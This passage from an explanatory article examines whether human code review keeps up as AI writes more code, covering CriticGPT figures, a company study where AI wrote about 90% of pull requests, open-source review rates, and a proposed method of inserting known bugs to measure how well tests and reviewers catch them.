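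Without CriticGPT, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to 6% of "flawless" answers. The paper presents this figure beside the 24%, but the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, whereas the 24% covers only those in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. CriticGPT was clearly better than chance at picking out bad answers, but this does not mean it helped people find four times as many.

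### A company that doubled its output

The contractors had nearly an hour for each short piece of code. Reviewers in a company have less time per change if models produce more code and the number of reviewers does not grow as fast. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026 for *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked the developers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

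They reached the target in the tenth month. By then, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. AI accounted for only part of the increase, and the researchers' main estimate is that using it multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

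| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number that received one rose by about two thirds. If the 89% in the table also describes early 2025, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

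Developers sometimes *revert* (undo) a merged change, often because it caused a problem. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same margin. This suggests that these authors were busier in general rather than repairing more mistakes.

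He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have blocked more bad changes, or developers may have abandoned more of their own.

### Reviews in other projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a small number of very active people.

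In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project reviews almost everything it merges, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. Results can differ this much depending on whether they are calculated across all changes or per project. Suppose one project merges 9,000 changes without review, and nine others merge 100 changes each and review them all. Then 91% of all changes had no review, even though the typical project reviewed everything.

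Among projects that merge some changes without review, *3100 Opinions* found that the rate of unreviewed merges for AI agents was 25% for bug fixes, 41% for reorganising existing code and 69% for changes to tests. For people, it was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. The paper suggests that projects skip review where they think the risk is low. Changes to tests may look harmless because they don't alter the program, but a bad test can let incorrect programs pass for years.

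At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in its sample merged faster than people's on average, and suggests that the agents' changes may have been smaller and more focused. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes were larger than the others.

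### Did reviewers miss more bugs?

None of these studies measures how many wrong programs the reviewers let through. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it. *3100 Opinions* acknowledges that the number of reviews and comments may not reflect how thorough a review was, and that some reviewing happens outside the platform where reviews are recorded.

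The share of changes reverted at He and colleagues' company stayed steady, which is some reassurance because a surge in serious bugs would probably have raised it. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change rather than fix it. He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, service failures and hard-to-maintain code, and that they cannot rule out harm to quality.

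If quality did stay the same, the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, which would mean that the company now depends on them. The models may also have made fewer mistakes. Or the human reviews may never have caught many bugs, in which case the company lost little by reviewing less.

A company could measure how well its tests, AI reviewers and human reviewers catch bugs by adapting the method that McAleese and colleagues used. It would insert known bugs into a random sample of pull requests, send them through the normal process, and count how many bugs each catches, removing any that remain before the code reaches customers. It would also need to include unaltered pull requests that it had checked carefully, to see how often each wrongly flags good code.
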